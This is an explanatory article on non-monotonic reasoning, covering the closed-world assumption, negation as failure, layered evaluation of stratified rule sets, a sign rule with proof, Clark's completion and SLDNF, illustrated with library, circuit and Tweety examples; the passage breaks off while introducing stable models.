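# Why removing a premise can make a conclusion true: non-monotonic reasoning under negation as failure and closed-world assumptions

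## What is the difference between monotonic and non-monotonic inference?

Inference is monotonic if adding a premise never removes a conclusion, and non-monotonic if it can. The deductive logic of mathematics is monotonic. Much everyday reasoning is non-monotonic, as are the many databases and rule-based programs that treat a statement as false when nothing in them supports it. Removing a premise can eliminate conclusions under either kind of inference, but it can create new ones only under non-monotonic inference. Since the RuleTaker dataset of 2020, this has been a practical problem for neural networks that answer questions from written facts and rules.

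### Theories, questions and "follows from"

A theory, in the sense that matters here, is a set of sentences from which someone has to answer a question. Some of the sentences are facts, which state that something holds of a named thing. Others are rules, if-then sentences whose conclusion one may draw when all the conditions hold. A very small theory has one of each:

- Ann is a member of the library.
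- If someone is a member of the library, that person may borrow books.

The answer to "May Ann borrow books?" is yes because the sentence "Ann may borrow books" follows from the theory. Logicians define "follows from" precisely in two standard ways. In the first, a sentence follows from a theory if it has a proof, which is a finite list of sentences that ends with it, where every line either belongs to the theory or comes from earlier lines by an accepted step of inference. In the second, a sentence follows from a theory if it is true in every model of the theory, which is a possible situation in which all the theory's sentences are true. In classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks, the two definitions give the same conclusions.

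### Why classical logic is monotonic

Write *T* for a theory and *A* and *B* for single sentences. Monotonicity is then the following property:

If *A* follows from *T*, then *A* also follows from *T* ∪ {*B*}.

Here *T* ∪ {*B*} is the theory *T* with any sentence *B* added, relevant or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines monotonicity this way and connects it with the origins of classical logic in mathematics, where a proof has to cover every contingency.

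One argument for monotonicity is based on proofs. Suppose *A* has a proof from *T*. Each line of that proof is either a sentence of *T* or follows from earlier lines by a step whose correctness depends only on the lines it uses. If we add *B* to *T*, every sentence of *T* is still available and every step is still correct, so the same proof works from the larger theory.

The other argument uses models, and the library example has few enough to count. There are eight possible situations, depending on whether Ann is a member, whether she may borrow books, and whether it is raining. The rule excludes the two in which Ann is a member and may not borrow, which leaves six. The fact that Ann is a member excludes another four, which leaves one situation with rain and one without. Ann may borrow books in both, so the conclusion follows. Adding the premise "It is raining" removes the dry situation,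 and the conclusion is still true in the one that remains. In general, an extra premise can rule out situations but cannot add any, so a conclusion that was true in all of them is true in all that remain.

A conclusion still follows even when a new premise contradicts it. If someone adds "Ann may not borrow books" to the theory, no situation makes all the premises true. Every sentence then counts as true in all such situations, because there are none, so "Ann may borrow books" still follows, along with its opposite and everything else. Classical logic therefore never withdraws a conclusion because of conflicting information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives this as one reason why classical logic is unsuitable for reasoning from inconsistent sources.

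Monotonicity also means that if a sentence does not follow from a theory in classical logic, it does not follow from any smaller part of that theory. Suppose *A* does not follow from *T*, and deleting a sentence *B* from *T* leaves a smaller theory *T*′. If *A* followed from *T*′, then by monotonicity it would still follow after *B* was put back. But putting *B* back gives *T*, from which *A* does not follow, so *A* does not follow from *T*′ either. Deleting "Ann is a member" can remove Ann's permission to borrow books, but no deletion can give her a permission that the full theory did not already support.

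### Conclusions that an exception can undo

McDermott and Doyle, in *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, gave the usual description of non-monotonic logic as one in which "the introduction of new axioms can invalidate old theorems". The stock example is a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly and Tweety is a bird, so one concludes that Tweety flies. If one then learns that Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion must be withdrawn. The encyclopedia article *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) stresses that this happens even though nobody has retracted any of the original premises. Tweety is still a bird, and birds still usually fly.

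"Birds usually fly" is hard to express in classical logic. Raymond Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* goes through the obvious attempts. "All birds fly" conflicts with the fact that penguins are birds that do not fly. A more careful rule says that a bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on. This rule is consistent but nearly useless, because to conclude that Tweety flies, one must prove that Tweety is not a penguin and not an ostrich, and "Tweety is a bird" does not prove either. Reiter instead proposed a rule whose condition is met when the attempt to prove that Tweety is an exception fails.

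With such a rule, both arguments for monotonicity fail. A step that relies on the absence of a proof depends on the whole theory, not just on the earlier lines of the list, so a new sentence can make it incorrect. The argument from models fails because the reasoner no longer checks every situation in which the premises are true. In effect, it checks only those in which Tweety is an ordinary bird. Learning that Tweety is a penguin rules out all of these, and the reasoner must then check situations it had previously ignored, in which Tweety may well not fly.

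Removing a premise can also add a conclusion in the Tweety example. Suppose a theory contains the rule about birds, the fact that Tweety is a bird and the fact that Tweety is a penguin. "Tweety flies" does not follow from this theory, but it does once the penguin fact is removed. This works only because the theory states separately that Tweety is a bird. If that had to be derived from "Tweety is a penguin" and a rule that penguins are birds, removing the penguin fact would also remove the reason to think Tweety is a bird, and nothing would follow about flying.

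Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes an agent that looks for holiday resorts. The agent concludes that guests can swim at a resort when it is told that the resort is on a beach. It withdraws that conclusion when it learns that the beach is in an enclosed bay next to a big city, and restores it when it learns that the resort is in British Columbia, where the rule about cities does not apply. Deleting "the resort is in British Columbia" from the full theory removes the conclusion about swimming, and then deleting "there is a big city" brings it back. The effect of deleting a fact depends on its place in the chain of exceptions.

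### Closed world, open world and failure to prove

A departures board at a railway station lists trains at 8:40 and 9:20 and none at 9:00. Nearly every traveller would conclude that there is no 9:00 train, although the board does not say so. This conclusion relies on the closed-world assumption (CWA), the convention that whatever cannot be proved from the theory is false. Under the open-world assumption (OWA), whatever can be neither proved nor disproved is unknown, so the traveller could not tell from the board whether there is a 9:00 train.

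The terms "open world" and "closed world" come from Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), which uses an airline's list of flights as an example. Reiter favoured the closed world largely because it removes the need to store negative facts. In one of the paper's illustrations, there are four teachers and three students, and a table with four entries records who teaches whom. If asked who does not teach student B, an open-world system returns nobody, because the table contains no negative information. People would expect it to return the two teachers who are not listed with B. To get that answer under the open-world assumption, someone would have to add the eight missing pairs, out of twelve possible, as negative facts. In a real airline's database, the negative facts would outnumber the positive ones far more heavily. Under the closed-world assumption, the system infers each negative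 fact from the absence of the positive one.

The closed-world assumption requires the list of facts to be complete. In Reiter's words, "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the staff who compile a flight schedule do not know whether an airline flies from Vancouver to Chicago and leave the route out, a reader who makes this assumption will conclude that it does not, even though the answer is unknown.

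The closed-world assumption alone is enough to make inference non-monotonic. Adding a 9:00 train to the board removes the conclusion "there is no 9:00 train", and deleting the entry restores it. As long as the rules contain no "not", though, deletions can create only negative conclusions like this one, not positive ones such as "there is a 10:00 train".

Negation as failure (NAF) changes that. It means reading "not *p*" as true when every attempt to prove *p* fails, and Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, states it as a rule of inference: from the failure of every possible proof of *P*, infer not-*P*. A condition of this sort can stand inside a rule. Suppose the station has one:

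- If there is not a 9:00 train, a bus leaves at 9:00.

When the board lists no 9:00 train, the attempt to prove that there is one fails, so the condition holds and it follows that a bus leaves at 9:00. Deleting the 9:00 train from the board therefore produces a new positive conclusion about a bus.

Negation as failure and the closed-world assumption are easy to confuse because both treat a missing proof as grounds for a "not". As the term is used here, the closed-world assumption determines the answer to a question after the rules have produced all the conclusions they can. Negation as failure is used earlier, as a condition that decides whether a rule applies, and its result can feed into further rules.

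Explicit negation, by contrast, is a stated or derived claim that something is false, such as a line on the board that reads "No train at 9:00 today". Poole and Mackworth's textbook uses separate symbols, ∼*a* for negation as failure and ¬*a* for the classical "not". The table compares the three notions in the station example.

| What the board shows | Is there a 9:00 train? (OWA) | Is there a 9:00 train? (CWA) | Does the bus rule apply? (NAF) |
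|---|---|---|---|
| A 9:00 train | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nothing about 9:00 | Unknown | No | Yes |
| "No train at 9:00 today" | No | No | Yes |

Erasing the explicit line from the board moves us from the bottom row to the middle one. An open-world reader's answer changes from no to unknown, while a closed-world reader gives the same answer as before and still concludes that the bus leaves.

### Where the ideas came from

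Programmers used negation as failure before anyone had a logical account of it. Sandewall (2008), in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, traces its early history, partly from memory as a participant. By 1970, Carl Hewitt's Planner, a language for proving theorems and controlling robots, had an operator named *thnot*, which succeeded exactly when the attempt to prove its argument failed. Hewitt's memo credits it to Terry Winograd. Alain Colmerauer added the same device to the programming language Prolog in 1972 to deal with problems in a system for answering questions in ordinary language. In 1975, Ivan Kramosil argued that rules of this kind could have no meaningful semantics because they are not monotonic. Reiter replied that the supposed proof rested on an incorrect definition of a theorem.

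Reiter's paper on closed-world databases and Clark's on negation as failure both appeared in 1978, in the volume *Logic and Data Bases*. Clark showed that the negative conclusions of the failure rule also follow in ordinary logic if one reads the database as a complete definition of its terms. Two years later, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted an issue to non-monotonic logics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the point when the field matured. The issue included Reiter's default logic, whose rules apply when their preconditions hold and there is no evidence against a further assumption. John McCarthy's circumscription reached similar results by assuming that as few things as possible are abnormal, so that Tweety counts as an ordinary bird until some sentence implies otherwise.

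## How can deleting a sentence make a conclusion true?

A few rules about an electrical circuit are enough to show a conclusion disappear and come back as the theory shrinks. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, the paper that introduced the RuleTaker dataset, wrote them by hand to test their neural networks and named the set Electricity2. (This is Peter Clark, not the Clark of *Negation as Failure*.) Four of the six rules matter here:

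- A circuit that has a switch is complete if the switch is on.
- A circuit that does not have a switch is complete.
- If a circuit is complete, a current runs through it.
- If a current runs through a circuit with a light bulb, the bulb glows.

The published example adds three facts: the circuit has a switch, the switch is on, and the circuit has a light bulb. The circuit is therefore complete, a current runs and the bulb glows.

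If we delete "The switch is on", neither rule about completeness applies, because one requires a circuit without a switch and nothing shows that this circuit's switch is on, as the other requires. No current runs and the bulb goes out. If we also delete "The circuit has a switch", only the fact about the light bulb is left. The attempt to prove that the circuit has a switch then fails, so the circuit counts as complete and the bulb lights again.

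If the same two facts are deleted in the opposite order, the bulb stays lit throughout. Once "The circuit has a switch" is gone, the circuit is complete whatever the theory contains about the switch's position. After this first deletion, the theory describes a switch that is on in a circuit that has no switch. This is an odd description of a circuit, but the published scenarios allow it. Clark and colleagues included each of the two facts with probability one half, so about a quarter of the scenarios should have this form.

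### The direct route and the indirect route

The two deletions each made something true, in different ways. Deleting "The switch is on" made "The light bulb is not glowing" true under the closed-world assumption. In this direct route, "not *p*" becomes true because *p* has lost its support. No rule needs to contain a "not", as the departures board example showed.

Deleting "The circuit has a switch" made a positive conclusion true, "The light bulb is glowing". This is the same indirect route that led to the conclusion about a bus at the station. A statement loses its support, so a rule that applies only when that statement cannot be proved now applies. That rule's conclusion can then lead to others. In the circuit, the first new conclusion is that the circuit is complete, and two more rules lead from there to the glowing bulb.

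Deleting a sentence can make a conclusion true even if that sentence doesn't appear under a "not" in any rule. Apt and Bol's survey *Logic Programming and Negation* (1994) writes the Tweety example with a rule that a bird flies if it is not abnormal, and a rule that penguins are abnormal. No rule has "not a penguin" as a condition. Deleting "Tweety is a penguin" removes the only support for "Tweety is abnormal". That statement can then no longer be proved, so the first rule concludes that Tweety flies.

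Deletion can even create a contradiction. Clark and colleagues also tested their networks on a version of the bird puzzle by the logician Marek Sergot, in which Colin is a wounded bird. One rule makes wounded birds abnormal, so the default rule that normal birds can fly does not apply to Colin. A separate rule implies, as an explicit negation, that the wounded cannot fly. If the rule that makes wounded birds abnormal is deleted, the default rule applies to Colin, and the theory implies both that he can fly and that he cannot. This could not happen in classical logic, because every part of a consistent theory is consistent.

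### Evaluating a theory layer by layer

Once rules contain "not", the order in which one applies them matters. Take a library with stricter rules than the one in the previous section. There are three possible facts about Ann:

- **M**: Ann is a member.
- **O**: Ann owes a fine.
- **D**: Ann has a disputed fine.

There are two rules:

- **R1**: Whoever owes a fine that is not disputed is suspended.
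- **R2**: A member who is not suspended may borrow books.

Suppose the theory contains M and O but not D, and a clerk applies R2 first. Nothing yet shows that Ann is suspended, so the clerk concludes that she may borrow. The clerk then applies R1 and finds that she is suspended. The permission is already on the list, although the condition that justified it no longer holds. To avoid this, the clerk must work out everyone who is suspended before applying any rule that depends on someone not being suspended.

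A theory is stratified if such an order exists for all its rules. This means every statement can be given a layer number so that, in each rule, the conclusion's number is at least as high as that of every plain condition and strictly higher than that of every statement under a "not". Apt, Blair and Walker identified stratified theories in 1988. An equivalent test uses the dependency graph, which has an arrow between two statements wherever one is a condition of a rule and the other is that rule's conclusion. *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models* states that a theory is stratified exactly when no cycle of arrows passes through a "not".

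The evaluation of a stratified theory then runs as follows:

1. Write down all the facts.
2. Go to the lowest layer that still has unused rules. Apply its rules to everything on the list and add their conclusions. A condition "not *p*" holds if *p* is not on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 for the same layer until its rules add nothing new. The layer is then finished.
4. Move up to the next layer. After the top layer, everything on the list is true and everything else is false.

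Step 2 is safe because any statement under a "not" belongs to a lower layer, which is already finished. If that statement is missing from the list, no later step can add it.

Let *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ be the rules of the successive layers and let *C*₀ be the set of facts. Then *C*ᵢ is the smallest set that contains *C*ᵢ₋₁ and every conclusion that the rules in *P*ᵢ yield from *C*ᵢ, where "not *A*" holds if *A* is not in *C*ᵢ₋₁. The final set *C*ₙ contains everything that is true. *Tabling with Sound Answer Subsumption* (2016) gives an equivalent formula, in which each layer's conclusions become facts for the next.

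There may be several ways to number the layers, but Apt and colleagues showed that the result does not depend on the choice. According to *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models*, the procedure takes time proportional to the size of the theory, once the rules are written out for each named individual. An unstratified theory may have no single result. According to *Answer Set Programming Made Easy* (2021), a cycle with an odd number of "not"s can leave a theory with no coherent reading, and one with an even number usually gives it several. Clark and colleagues discarded unstratified theories when they generated their data, and evaluated the rest layer by layer.

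The circuit needs only two layers, one for the facts about its parts and one for everything that follows from them. The library needs three. Membership, fines and disputes belong to layer 1, suspension to layer 2, and permission to borrow to layer 3. With all three facts present, the evaluation goes like this:

1. The list starts as M, O and D. Layer 1 has no rules, so it is finished.
2. In layer 2, R1 requires a fine that is not disputed. D is on the list, so R1 does not apply, and layer 2 ends without a suspension.
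3. In layer 3, R2 requires a member who is not suspended. M is on the list and "Ann is suspended" is not, so R2 adds "Ann may borrow".

### Deleting facts and rules in the library

Running the same procedure on every subset of the three facts gives eight results.

| Facts in the theory | Is Ann suspended? | May Ann borrow? |
|---|---|---|
| none | No | No |
| M | No | **Yes** |
| O | Yes | No |
| D | No | No |
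| M, O | Yes | No |
| M, D | No | **Yes** |
| O, D | No | No |
| M, O, D | No | **Yes** |

(D without O is a strange state of affairs, like the switch in the circuit without one. No rule connects the two sentences, so the evaluation treats them as independent.)

Deleting D, then O, then M from the bottom row changes "Ann may borrow" from true to false, back to true, and then to false again. Without D, the fine is no longer disputed, so Ann is suspended. Without O, there is no fine, so she is not suspended. Without M, she is not a member, so she may not borrow whether or not she is suspended. Of the six orders in which the three facts can be deleted, only this one restores a lost permission. Deleting O first, for example, leaves Ann's permission intact until M is deleted.

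The table also contains all twelve possible deletions of a single fact. Four of them turn "Ann may borrow" from true to false, and seven leave it unchanged. The remaining one, deleting O when the only facts are M and O, turns it from false to true.

Deleting a rule can have the same effect, because rules are sentences too. With M and O as the only facts, R1 implies that Ann is suspended, so she may not borrow. If R1 is deleted and both facts remain, nothing follows from Ann's fine, and no rule can lead to a suspension. The attempt to prove one fails, so R2 applies and Ann may borrow.

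In classical logic, "Ann may borrow" does not follow from any of the eight subsets, because even with M, O and D all present, Ann might be suspended for some other reason. Negation as failure adds the premise that she is not suspended. Every conclusion that deleting a sentence creates depends on premises added in this way.

Simplifying the rules during evaluation shows exactly where monotonicity breaks down. Baral, in *Knowledge representation, reasoning and declarative problem solving with Answer sets*, calls this partial evaluation. Once the lower layers are finished, every condition about them has a known answer, so one can delete the conditions that hold and discard any rule with a condition that does not. In the library, layer 3 contains only R2. If Ann is suspended, R2 disappears for her. If she is not, it becomes "If Ann is a member, she may borrow". Either way no "not" remains, so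 inference within the layer is monotonic. But deleting O from M and O, a change in a lower layer, adds the simplified rule to layer 3, and adding a rule can create conclusions even in monotonic inference.

If the library's records are complete, deleting O means that Ann has paid her fine. If they are incomplete, it may mean that someone has lost the record. Under the evaluation, Ann may borrow in both cases.

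### The sign rule

Theories in the RuleTaker data have up to 16 facts, so a table like the one above would need up to 65,536 rows. But one can often tell which way a deletion could change an answer without evaluating anything, by counting the "not"s between the deleted sentence and the question.

A path starts at a statement, and each step goes from a statement to the conclusion of a rule that has that statement as a condition, with or without a "not". The path's count is the number of "not"s on the conditions it passes through. The conclusion of a fact is the fact itself. If a sentence's conclusion is the statement in question, there is a path with no steps, and its count is zero, which is even.

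Now take a stratified theory, a sentence *s* with conclusion *c*, and a question *q* that does not itself contain "not". The sign rule has three parts:

- If every path from *c* to *q* has an even count, deleting *s* can only hurt: it may turn *q* from true to false, but never from false to true.
- If every path has an odd count, deleting *s* can only help: it may turn *q* from false to true, but never from true to false.
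- If there is no path, deleting *s* has no effect on *q*.

For the question "May Ann borrow?", the counts are these:

| Deleted sentence | "Not"s on the path to "Ann may borrow" | Count | Possible effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (member) | none | 0 | Can only hurt |
| O (owes a fine) | "not suspended" | 1 | Can only help |
| D (disputed fine) | "not disputed", "not suspended" | 2 | Can only hurt |
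| R1 (suspension) | "not suspended" | 1 | Can only help |
| R2 (borrowing) | none | 0 | Can only hurt |

D is the least obvious case. It appears in the rules only under a "not", yet deleting it can never help Ann, because the "not" in R1 and the "not" in R2 cancel out. Deleting D can hurt her, although it changes nothing if the theory contains M and D but not O.

For a negative question, such as "Is it true that Ann may not borrow?", every count goes up by one, which swaps "hurt" and "help". This also covers the direct route. If a theory's rules contain no "not", every path to a positive statement has a count of zero, so deletion can only hurt positive conclusions and only help negative ones.

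#### Proof

Suppose the paths from *c* to *q* all have even counts or all have odd counts. Call a statement intermediate if it lies on a path from *c* to *q*, including *c* and *q* themselves. For any intermediate statement *p*, the paths from *c* to *p* are also either all even or all odd. If one were even and another odd, we could extend both with the same path from *p* to *q* and get an even path and an odd path from *c* to *q*, contrary to the assumption. Joining two paths may produce a loop, but loops in a stratified theory contain no "not"s, so they do not change whether the count is even or odd.

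Every intermediate statement is therefore either even or odd, according to the number of "not"s between *c* and it. The statement *c* is even, because the path with no steps has none. The claim to prove is this:

*Deleting s never makes an even statement true, and never makes an odd statement false.*

The sign rule is this claim applied to *q*.

The proof works through the layers from lowest to highest and, within each layer, follows the order in which statements join the list. In a rule whose conclusion *p* is an intermediate statement, deleting *s* cannot affect a condition that no path from *c* reaches. Any other condition also concerns an intermediate statement. That statement has the same parity as *p* if the condition is plain, and the opposite parity if the condition has a "not", because the step to *p* then adds one "not".

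Suppose first that *p* is even and is true after the deletion. Some rule produced it, and that rule was also in the original theory. Its plain conditions are even statements that are true after the deletion. By the claim for earlier statements, the deletion did not make them true, so they were true before. Its "not" conditions concern odd statements that are false after the deletion, and by the same claim these were also false before. All the rule's conditions therefore held in the original theory, so *p* was already true there.

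Now suppose that *p* is odd and was true before the deletion. The rule that produced it cannot be *s*, because the conclusion of *s* is *c*, which is even. So the rule is still in the theory. Its plain conditions concern odd statements that were true, and the deletion did not make them false. Its "not" conditions concern even statements that were false, and the deletion did not make them true. The rule still applies, and *p* is still true. ∎

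If no path leads from *c* to *q*, no derivation of *q* uses *s*, and no "not" on a path to *q* depends on *s*. This proves the third part of the rule. The proof treats facts as rules without conditions. A rule about "whoever" or "someone" stands for one copy per named person, so we can delete the copies one at a time and apply the result to each deletion. An explicit negation such as "Colin cannot fly" counts as a separate statement, not as the absence of "Colin can fly", so the sign rule does not detect contradictions between the two.

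#### Published relatives of the rule

A non-monotonic theory can be monotonic for selected inputs and outputs. In *Restricted Monotonicity*, Lifschitz (1993) named this property restricted monotonicity and argued that people who write such theories should identify where they expect it and check that it holds. The library example has this property for memberships and disputes, because recording more of either can never make Ann lose her permission to borrow. A library would presumably want that guarantee, since members might otherwise lose permission to borrow by disputing a fine.

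In the same year, Turner proved a theorem close to the sign rule, which Baral's textbook presents. It applies to theories with a "signing", which divides all the statements into two groups so that, in every rule, the conclusion and the plain conditions fall into one group and the statements under "not" fall into the other. In the library, "member", "disputed" and "may borrow" form one group, and "owes a fine" and "suspended" form the other. Adding facts from one group never removes a conclusion in that group or adds one in the other. Turner's theorem also covers some theories that the sign rule excludes because they are not stratified, such as a pair of rules that each have the other's conclusion under a "not". But it requires the whole theory to divide this way, whereas the sign rule depends only on the paths between one sentence and one question.

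Maher (2021), in *On Signings and the Well-Founded Semantics*, describes a procedure that avoids the slow work of counting the paths one by one. It works backwards from the question, which is marked with a plus. It copies each mark to the plain conditions of the rules that lead to the marked item, reverses it for conditions under a "not", and repeats until no new marks appear. Maher used the marks to save computation by finding out whether a program needs only the positive or only the negative conclusions about each property, but they also show how deletion can affect the answer. If a sentence's conclusion has only a plus, deleting the sentence can only hurt the answer, and if it has only a minus, deleting the sentence can only help. The procedure takes time proportional to the size of the dependency graph.

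Some statements receive both marks, and for these, counting does not determine the direction. Maher applied the procedure to a program for defeasible logic, a logic of rules with exceptions, and found that five of the program's twelve properties and relations might be needed both positively and negatively.

#### When the paths disagree

A staircase light with a switch at each end shows why. The light is on when both switches are up or both are down. If the theory records only which switches are up, two rules describe it:

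- If the upper switch is up and the lower switch is up, the light is on.
- If the upper switch is not up and the lower switch is not up, the light is on.

"The upper switch is up" has a path with no "not" through the first rule and a path with one "not" through the second. If both switches are up, the light is on, and deleting "The upper switch is up" turns it off. If only the upper switch is up, the light is off, and deleting the same sentence turns it on. The effect of the deletion depends on what else is in the theory, so it can't be determined by counting "not"s.

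Mixed paths do not always make both outcomes possible. In the Electricity2 rules, "The circuit has a switch" has a path without a "not", through the rule about a switch that is on, and a path with one, through the rule about circuits without a switch. Yet deleting the sentence cannot put the bulb out, because any circuit that loses its switch becomes complete by the second rule. The two rules are equivalent to a simpler one: a circuit is complete if it has no switch or if its switch is on. In that form, the sentence appears only under a "not". The sign rule therefore depends on how the rules are written, and counting the "not"s can give different results for two theories that give the same answers for every set of facts.

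## What does a rule that says "not provable" mean?

The layered evaluation gives exactly one set of answers for every stratified theory. But it is a procedure and doesn't define "not", and it gives no answer when a statement depends on the failure of its own proof. Logicians have proposed many definitions that go further, and the four most important are Reiter's closed-world assumption, Clark's completion, stable models and the well-founded semantics. Each handles a case that the one before it cannot. Their answers often match for a full theory but differ from one another once someone deletes a sentence from it.

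### Reiter's closed-world assumption

A basic fact is a statement about named things that contains no "not", "and", "or" or "if", such as "Ann is a member". Reiter defined the closed-world assumption as an addition to the theory. For every basic fact *A* that does not follow from *T* in classical logic, add "not *A*":

CWA(*T*) = *T* ∪ {not *A* : *A* is a basic fact that does not follow from *T*}

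A conclusion holds under the assumption if it follows from CWA(*T*), again in classical logic.

Both steps use classical logic, so the non-monotonicity comes from the set of added negations, which often grows when *T* shrinks. A basic fact that does not follow from *T* cannot follow from a smaller theory *T*′ either, so CWA(*T*′) has all the added negations of CWA(*T*). The two-sentence library from the beginning contains the fact that Ann is a member and the rule that members may borrow. Both basic facts about Ann follow, so the assumption adds nothing. If we delete "Ann is a member", neither follows, and the assumption adds "Ann is not a member" and "Ann may not borrow".

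Reiter showed that a system can find closed-world answers without working out the added negations. It answers simple positive questions from the original theory and combines the results with set operations. For example, to find who does not teach student B, it takes the list of all teachers and removes those who teach B.

The closed-world assumption leads to a contradiction when a theory contains an "or" statement but implies neither alternative. One of Reiter's databases contains the sentence that everyone is in city B or city V, but gives the locations of only two of the four people. For a third person, *c*, an open-world system answers "B or V". Under the closed-world assumption, "*c* is in B" is false because it does not follow from the database, and "*c* is in V" is false for the same reason. This contradicts the sentence that everyone is in one of the two cities.

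In classical logic, a rule with "not" in its condition is equivalent to a statement with an "or" of this kind. For example, "A member who is not suspended may borrow" is equivalent to "Every member is suspended or may borrow". Given the premise "Ann is a member", it follows that Ann is suspended or may borrow, but neither half follows by itself. Under the closed-world assumption, both are therefore false, which contradicts the theory. Every statement then follows, including that Ann may borrow and that she may not. Deleting "Ann is a member" removes the contradiction, and the only conclusions left about Ann are that she is not a member, not suspended and not allowed to borrow.

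The classical reading loses the direction of the rule. "A member who may not borrow is suspended" is equivalent to the same "or" sentence, so in classical logic it means the same as the library's rule. Whoever wrote the rule meant that the library first determines who is suspended and then lets everyone else borrow.

Reiter proved that the problem cannot arise in a consistent theory of Horn sentences. A Horn sentence, written out with "or", contains at most one basic fact without a "not". "If *a* and *b*, then *c*" is a Horn sentence because it amounts to "not *a*, or not *b*, or *c*". The library's borrowing rule is not one, because "suspended" and "may borrow" both appear without a "not". Reiter also showed that purely negative sentences do not affect the closed-world answers of a consistent Horn theory, which is why erasing "No train at 9:00 today" from the departures board did not change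 the closed-world reader's answer.

Jack Minker proposed a more cautious version of the assumption. Marek, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, describes it as accepting only conclusions that are true in all minimal models. A minimal model is one that stops being a model if any of its true basic facts are made false. Ann's theory has two minimal models. In one she is suspended and may not borrow, and in the other she may borrow and is not suspended. Minker's version avoids the contradiction but doesn't settle whether she may borrow, so it does not give the answer the library intended.

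### Clark's completion

Clark kept the direction of the rules by treating them as definitions. To form the completion of a theory, collect all the rules with the same conclusion, join their sets of conditions with "or", and replace "if" with "if and only if". A fact becomes a statement that is simply true, and a statement that no fact or rule supports becomes false. If the library's records contain M (Ann is a member) and O (she owes a fine), the completion is this:

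- "Ann is a member" is true.
- "Ann owes a fine" is true.
- "Ann has a disputed fine" is false.
- Ann is suspended if and only if she owes a fine and has no disputed fine.
- Ann may borrow if and only if she is a member and is not suspended.

It follows in classical logic that Ann is suspended and may not borrow.

Deleting O from the theory changes the second line of the completion from "true" to "false" rather than removing it. The completion of the smaller theory is therefore not part of the completion of the larger one, so the monotonicity of classical logic does not prevent it from implying things the larger one does not. The new completion implies that Ann is not suspended and may borrow. Deleting the suspension rule has the same effect, because the fourth line then becomes "'Ann is suspended' is false".

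With more people, the lines need variables. If Ann and Bob are the only recorded members, the completion contains "*x* is a member if and only if *x* is Ann or *x* is Bob". Concluding that Carol is not a member also requires the premise that different names stand for different people, since "Carol" could otherwise be another name for Ann. Apt and Bol include such premises in the definition of the completion.

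#### The search procedure SLDNF

Nobody needs to write out the completion to use it. The procedure SLDNF extends SLD resolution, Robert Kowalski's method for rules without "not", by adding negation as failure. It works backwards from the question:

1. Start a list of things to prove, with the question as its only entry.
2. Choose an entry. If it has no "not", look for a fact or rule with that conclusion and replace the entry with the rule's conditions. A fact has no conditions, so the entry disappears. If several facts or rules fit, each one starts a separate branch of the search.
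3. If the entry is "not *A*", start a separate search for *A*. If that search fails after finitely many steps, remove the entry. If it finds a proof of *A*, the current branch fails.
4. The answer is yes if some branch empties its list, and no if every branch fails.

With M and O recorded, proving "Ann may borrow" requires "Ann is a member" and "not suspended". Her membership is in the records. Testing "not suspended" takes a separate search for a proof that Ann is suspended, which requires "Ann owes a fine" and "not disputed". The fine is in the records, and a further search finds no dispute, so "not disputed" holds. The suspension therefore has a proof, "not suspended" fails, and the answer is no. Without O, the search for a suspension fails because no fine is recorded, so "not suspended" holds and the answer is yes.

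Whatever SLDNF concludes also follows from the completion. *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar et al., 1983) proves a partial converse. If a theory's rules contain no "not", and "not *A*" follows from its completion, then the search for *A* fails after finitely many steps.

Clark's result requires the procedure to test "not *A*" only when *A* concerns named things. Apt and Bol show what can happen otherwise with two sentences: a number is positive if it is not zero, and 0 is zero. When asked whether any number is positive, most Prolog systems search for a number that is zero, find 0, conclude that "not zero" fails, and answer no. Yet the same systems answer yes when asked whether 1 is positive.

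#### Where the completion fails

The rule "*p* if *p*" gives no reason to believe *p*. Under Reiter's assumption, *p* is false because it does not follow from the theory. But the rule's completion, "*p* if and only if *p*", holds whether *p* is true or false, so it does not determine which. SLDNF keeps reducing *p* to *p* and never finishes.

Loops like this are common in ordinary rules. Suppose the library also suspends anyone who lives with a suspended person. Ann, a member with no fine of her own, lives with Bob, who owes an undisputed fine, so both are suspended. If we delete Bob's fine, each suspension is supported only by the other. The theory is still stratified, and the layered evaluation concludes that neither is suspended and Ann may borrow. The completion implies only that Ann is suspended if and only if Bob is. This is true if both are suspended and also if neither is, so under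 Clark's definition "Ann may borrow" does not follow, although deleting the fine should have made it follow. Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017) trace the layered evaluation and the well-founded semantics to David Harel's 1980 criticism of this weakness.

The rule "*p* if not *p*" has the completion "*p* if and only if not *p*", which is a contradiction. A single rule of this form anywhere in a theory can make every statement follow from the theory's completion. Taisuke Sato proved that a completion has a model if no statement depends on itself through an odd number of "not"s.

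SLDNF can also miss conclusions that follow from the completion. For example, the completion of the rules "*p* if *q*", "*p* if not *q*" and "*q* if *q*" implies *p*, because *q* is either true or false and *p* follows in both cases. SLDNF cannot derive *p*, because its search for *q* never ends. Melvin Fitting therefore proposed reading the completion with a third truth value for searches that neither succeed nor fail. "*p* if and only if not *p*" is then no longer a contradiction, since both sides can have the third value. Ann's and Bob's suspensions also get the third value, so this reading does not settle their case.

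### Stable models

In 1988, Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, found a definition that handles Ann and Bob's loop correctly. It tests guesses. Let *G* be any set of basic facts, understood as a guess at everything that is true. The reduct of the theory *T* for *G* is what remains after two changes:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not *A*" where *A* belongs to *G*.
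2. Delete all the "not" conditions from the rules that remain.

The reduct contains no "not", so its conclusions are everything that its facts and rules produce. The guess *G* is a stable model if the set of these conclusions, written Γ(*G*), equals *G*.

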